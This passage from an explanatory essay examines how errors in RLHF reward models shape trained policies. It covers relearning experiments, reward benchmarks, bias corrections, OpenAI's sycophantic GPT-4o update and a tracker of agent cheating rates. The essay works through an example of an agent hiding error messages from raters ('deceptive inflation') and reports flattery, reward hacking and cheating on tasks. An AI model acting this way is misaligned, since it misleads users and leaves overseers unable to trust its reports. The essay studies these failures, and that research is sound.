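One of their tasks was to make a simulated robot, HalfCheetah, run forwards. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's total training time ranged up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran the loop ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward model. Training the samplers for longer improved their performance but made the relearners perform worse.

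Most of the clips compared in the 8-million-step runs showed good running, while those in the 1-million-step runs covered bad and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward models from the longer runs fitted good running too closely and gave poor guidance to a robot that was still flailing. Every relearner started at that stage and needed the guidance, although the sampler no longer did.

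Relearners failed in a different way in a second task, where the agent moved around a grid with two rooms and earned reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and a reward model could give some of its squares very high scores by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. Difficulty in learning can't explain these failures, because the researchers calculated each relearner's policy directly from the reward model. When they averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Five networks are unlikely to overrate the same square, so averaging lowers the accidental high scores.

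The outer-room squares belong in the second row of the four-case table, since v rates them highly and their true value is low. The HalfCheetah result may also involve errors in the low-value region. A reward model could rank all bad running below good running, and so satisfy Wentworth's loophole for a perfect optimiser, yet order the bad runs so inaccurately that a new optimiser never improves. The experiment doesn't distinguish this from accidental high scores. Either way, "accurate where the optimiser goes" has to include everywhere a new optimiser goes on its way to a good policy. Comparisons between bad outcomes are useful for this, such as the 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons in which both answers were unsafe.

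Relearning doesn't always fail. McKinney and colleagues found no harm from longer sampler training in a simpler grid. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar test of feedback-corrected reward functions in simulators of traffic, glucose control and a pandemic. New policies were nearly optimal in all three. But in the glucose simulator, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the feedback stage had used. The paper therefore recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the feedback stage.

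In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a fresh policy trained with the final reward model won 54.24% of comparisons on a standard test of instruction-following, and the policy that had trained alongside it won 53.28%. Wolf and colleagues' best version also restarted the policy in every round. These policies started as competent language models, whose answers probably resembled many of the labelled ones, whereas the HalfCheetah relearners started with random movements.

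### Outcomes that nobody can afford to visit

Retraining corrects v only after the policy has produced something that v overrates. This delay does little harm when training a chatbot, because raters can read a dangerous answer before any patient does. But when an agent acts in the world, reaching an overrated outcome even once can cause harm.

Suppose v overrates deleting a company's only backup, and raters check a random 1% of the agent's actions. On average, the agent would make this mistake 100 times before a rater checked one. If raters instead checked every action after the agent took it, one deletion would still happen, and labelling it correctly would improve v but not recover the data.

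In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on clips from an untrained agent before reinforcement learning began, to make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy. This precaution guards against lasting damage to the agent's learning, but not to the world the agent acts in.

Raters could instead judge outcomes before they happen. Reddy and others (2020), cited by McKinney and colleagues, asked people to evaluate hypothetical behaviour generated by a model of the environment. This requires a model that can predict the results of the agent's actions. A person or search method must also find the dangerous action first, and Tyre worried that powerful AI would create options nobody has thought of.

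Pessimism could prevent some of these first visits, by keeping the scores of unfamiliar actions low until raters have judged them.

### Raters who see only part of the outcome

All of this assumes that the labels are right. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied raters who see only part of what happened and rely on their beliefs about the rest. They proved that if the same outcome always looks the same to the rater, a reward model trained on even unlimited comparisons learns how good an outcome looks rather than how good it is.

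One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that raters read. The numbers here are made up. The installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The agent can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 and leaves the log empty. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the job, so the rater values an empty log at 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.8.

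That is better than −5, so raters prefer the empty log to the error message. The policy that hides errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 4.6, while the honest policy is worth 2.5. The true value of hiding errors is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. Once the policy hides its errors, the loop collects many more empty logs, but raters judge each one as before, so even a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of −0.8 more precise.

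Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation": the policy looks better by making raters overestimate it more. They also describe "overjustification", in which a policy gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less. For example, if raters suspect a silent log means the agent did nothing, the agent may fill the log with detail they would rather not read. They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these things, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

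A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. The correction found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, different value functions would have produced the same comparisons, so no amount of data could have identified the right one.

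Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the gold reward both labelled the answers and measured success.

If raters learned that this agent's empty logs always hide a failure, they would value those logs at −8, and the agent would no longer benefit from hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value disappears if raters know the policy exactly and reason perfectly about it, but consider this unrealistic. Raters would also have to relearn the policy's behaviour in every round of the loop, because each round changes it.

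## What reward model tests and deployed systems show

The reward models that companies use in their products can't be checked against a gold reward, because nobody has one. Researchers can still test these models on answers of known quality and search for outputs they score wrongly. Once a trained system is in use, its behaviour may also reveal errors in the reward it was trained on.

### Picking an answer and training a policy

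A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers whose quality is already known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model gets full credit if it scores the correct answer highest. Errors in ordering the other three don't lower its score, and these are the same errors that are harmless under Wentworth's loophole.

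Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark score predicts how useful a reward model is. For best-of-n, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open language model, write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per question. The quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. They chose a weak language model because stronger ones gave mostly correct answers, which left the reward models little to choose between.

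They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad, trained on reversed preferences. The paper lists each reward model's results but gives no correlation for PPO, so the correlations below come from those results.

| Use of the reward model | Correlation with benchmark, all 17 | Without the three bad ones |
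|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

The benchmark easily identifies a reward model trained on reversed labels. Among the other 14 reward models, higher scores correlated with worse policies after PPO.

Most of this reversal comes from three reward models built on a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored highest of the 17 on the benchmark (70% to 73%) and made the best picks in best-of-16. But PPO with these models raised the policy's average test result only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. Nine reward models built on Tulu models and trained at least partly on Tulu's own preference data scored between 50% and 69% on the benchmark. PPO with each of these nine produced a policy that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7.

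So the same reward model could be excellent at choosing among Tulu's answers but poor at training Tulu, possibly because the two uses require accuracy on different answers. Best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely, so the reward model only has to pick out the best of the answers Tulu already gives. PPO can move the policy much further, so the reward model has to score answers that Tulu rarely or never gave. The sizes of the scores also affect PPO but not best-of-n, as in Razin and colleagues' example of a perfectly accurate reward model that trains a policy slowly.

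Malik and colleagues found that the gap remained when they weakened the KL penalty. They don't report how accurate the reward models were on the trained policies' answers, which would help separate these explanations. Their PPO results also come from the best checkpoint of each reward model's runs, so they can't show whether a policy got worse later in training.

Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with several other benchmarks. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after RLHF.

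### A test with two good answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can tell good answers apart. Each of its 2,830 questions has two answers, one of which ignores what the particular user wanted. Human raters gave even these answers average marks of at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but less than 1.5 for meeting the user's needs. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

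In the main test, the reward models received the question but not the user's history, so even a perfect judge of general quality would have made mistakes. Adding the history lowered accuracy, probably because the models had never learned to use it.

Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a very small language model. A larger language model, which was given each user's needs, graded the results. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

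The paper calls its benchmark's correlation strong, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show how precisely it measured each model's accuracy, but they are little evidence of whether the ranking would predict results for a seventh reward model.

The least accurate of the six was internlm2-1_8b-reward, at 49% to 59%. It ruined two of Shang and colleagues' policies despite doing fairly well on their accuracy test. A harder test among good answers might have helped predict this, but one case is weak evidence.

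### Scoring every one-word answer

Benchmarks contain only the answers that someone thought to include. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limitation by scoring every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It tested ten open reward models, whose vocabularies contain roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

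Most tokens got low scores, and a small number scored much higher. In eight of the ten models, scores also separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than mildly negative words from very negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the models distinguished more sharply among those. The models seem to make their finest distinctions among plausible answers to the question, which is where those distinctions matter for perfect optimisation.

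The lowest scores were less consistent. Of two reward models from the same developer, one gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mainly to fragments of computer code. This difference would not affect an optimiser that can answer "love", because that answer scores higher than any of these.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with people's, using about 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The comparisons covered more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

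| Items | Average τ between models and people | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | about 65% |
| People's top 100 | 0.19 | about 60% |
| People's bottom 100 | 0.08 | about 54% |

The reward models did little better than chance at ranking the items people ranked lowest. These errors are mostly misrankings within the low-value region, which are harmless under Wentworth's loophole. But the models weren't much more accurate on the items people ranked highest. The disagreement between the models and people might also come partly from the human rankings, since the site's visitors aren't a representative sample and some items had very few comparisons.

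The comparison also revealed errors that the loophole doesn't cover. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups often appear in rejected training answers, so reward models learn to give them low scores. If the same thing happens in ordinary conversation, a good answer could lose points just for mentioning such a group. That would be an error in the third row of the four-case table, where v is low and true value is high.

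The study also found scores that an optimiser could exploit. In one model, "LOVE" was the best single-token answer to the original question, with a score of 4.6. A search over three-token answers found "LIFE." with two asterisks in front, which scored 9.4. With longer answers, the search found ungrammatical strings of enthusiastic words that scored about as highly. Nobody trained a policy on these scores, so the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would find such strings.

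### Blunt mistakes and hedged ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for known faults. In one test, the models scored correct and wrong answers to questions, each stated either directly or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They wanted the models to rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

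All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. This misranking of bad answers is harmless if the optimiser can find a direct correct answer that v scores higher. But a language model that doesn't know the answer may have to choose between a direct guess and a hedged one, and these reward models favour the direct guess.

Hedging the correct answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because they often scored an unhedged wrong answer above the hedged correct one. An optimiser can exploit this error directly. For the ibuprofen question, v might score "Yes, it's safe" above "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it could be risky".

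The reward models also showed sycophancy, a tendency to favour agreement with the user over accuracy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model had got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

### Flaws that raise the score

These tests look for faults that researchers already suspect. To find new ones, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose features that a reward model might wrongly favor. Other language models rewrote answers to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's score but Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the answer without it.

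One study examined Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. Ten of the 17 candidate biases passed a strict test on new prompts, including a preference for three spaces between words when users asked for political opinions. In a separate test with questions about fictitious events, adding invented details raised the score by an average of 2.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of that size means a 93% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred the version with invented details only 16% of the time.

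Both errors reward a worse answer over a better one, but rewarding invented details would probably do more damage than rewarding extra spaces. An optimiser can add extra spaces to the best answer as easily as to a bad one, so people would get a good answer that is annoying to read. Inventing details about an event that never happened makes the answer false.

It also matters how often the base policy already shows a flaw. The table gives the share of sampled answers that contained some of the rewarded features before anyone rewrote the answers.

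| Feature | Type of question | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | 0% |
| A made-up quotation from an official | Fictitious events | 1.6% |
| A claim to learn continuously | The chatbot's own nature | 10.2% |
| Encouragement to gather more evidence | Conspiracy theories | 16.5% |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because it rarely produces the text that would earn the reward. Shang and colleagues give the same reason why some errors are benign. But the last two features are common enough that training could reinforce them early.

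The judge's opinion serves as the true value here, but some of the judge's preferences are debatable. For example, one of the ten biases is advising a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory to speak to a mental health professional, which many developers would want a chatbot to do.

### Removing a bias can create another

Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases they found. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature and over answers without it, and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. Before the model scored each answer, they subtracted the part of the answer's activation that lay along this direction.

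This reduced biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-64 test on school mathematics, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed for sycophancy because it weakened the reward models' preference for answers that agreed with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

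The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Developers had trained newer ones to avoid this bias, but some overcorrected and preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a policy is trained after such a correction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. The strongest penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the base policy's level.

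Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty shifted optimisation from making answers longer to making them more confident. Hedging makes answers longer, so the penalty discouraged it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Shorter answers may also have given the model less text in which to work out the facts, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule out this kind of failure. They kept the reward model, the correction, the true values and the test answers the same and changed only the base policy. The correction succeeds with one base policy and does harm with another, but every benchmark score is identical in the two cases, even if the tester knows the true value of every test answer.

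The remedy is to train policies with both the original and the corrected reward model, then compare their answers for true value and for other biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none had reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. The 30 included Fein and colleagues' method, which several of the same researchers had developed. In their own best-of-n tests, the method improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

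### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The company started withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

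OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

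A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 7, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If user ratings have a weight of 10%, the frank answer wins by 7.7 to 7.2. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 7.6 to 7.1, even though the main signal is as accurate as before.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the other results, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

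The user trials were also weak because they measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward signal measured. If users like flattery, a policy that flatters them will do well on both the trials and the reward signal.

A flattering answer that encourages a bad decision has a low true value and a high proxy value, so this wasn't an error in the low-value region. But OpenAI's account is an early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time. The update also included newer data and changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI thought might each have contributed. The case therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings.

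### Cheating in current systems

Models are much stronger now, but they still do things their developers don't want. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, including tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. The results cover 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
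| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The wide range of rates shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable in a current model. These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios and could be quite different in ordinary use.

Gray Swan's tests recorded what the models did but not how their training rewarded it, so these figures do not show whether reward model error caused the cheating. A model might cheat because a reward model scored cheating highly, or because an automatic checker passed work that only appeared to be finished. It might also have learned to cheat from human examples, or its training might not have included a similar situation. A developer could investigate by checking whether the rewards it used in training score the cheating runs higher than honest attempts at the same tasks.
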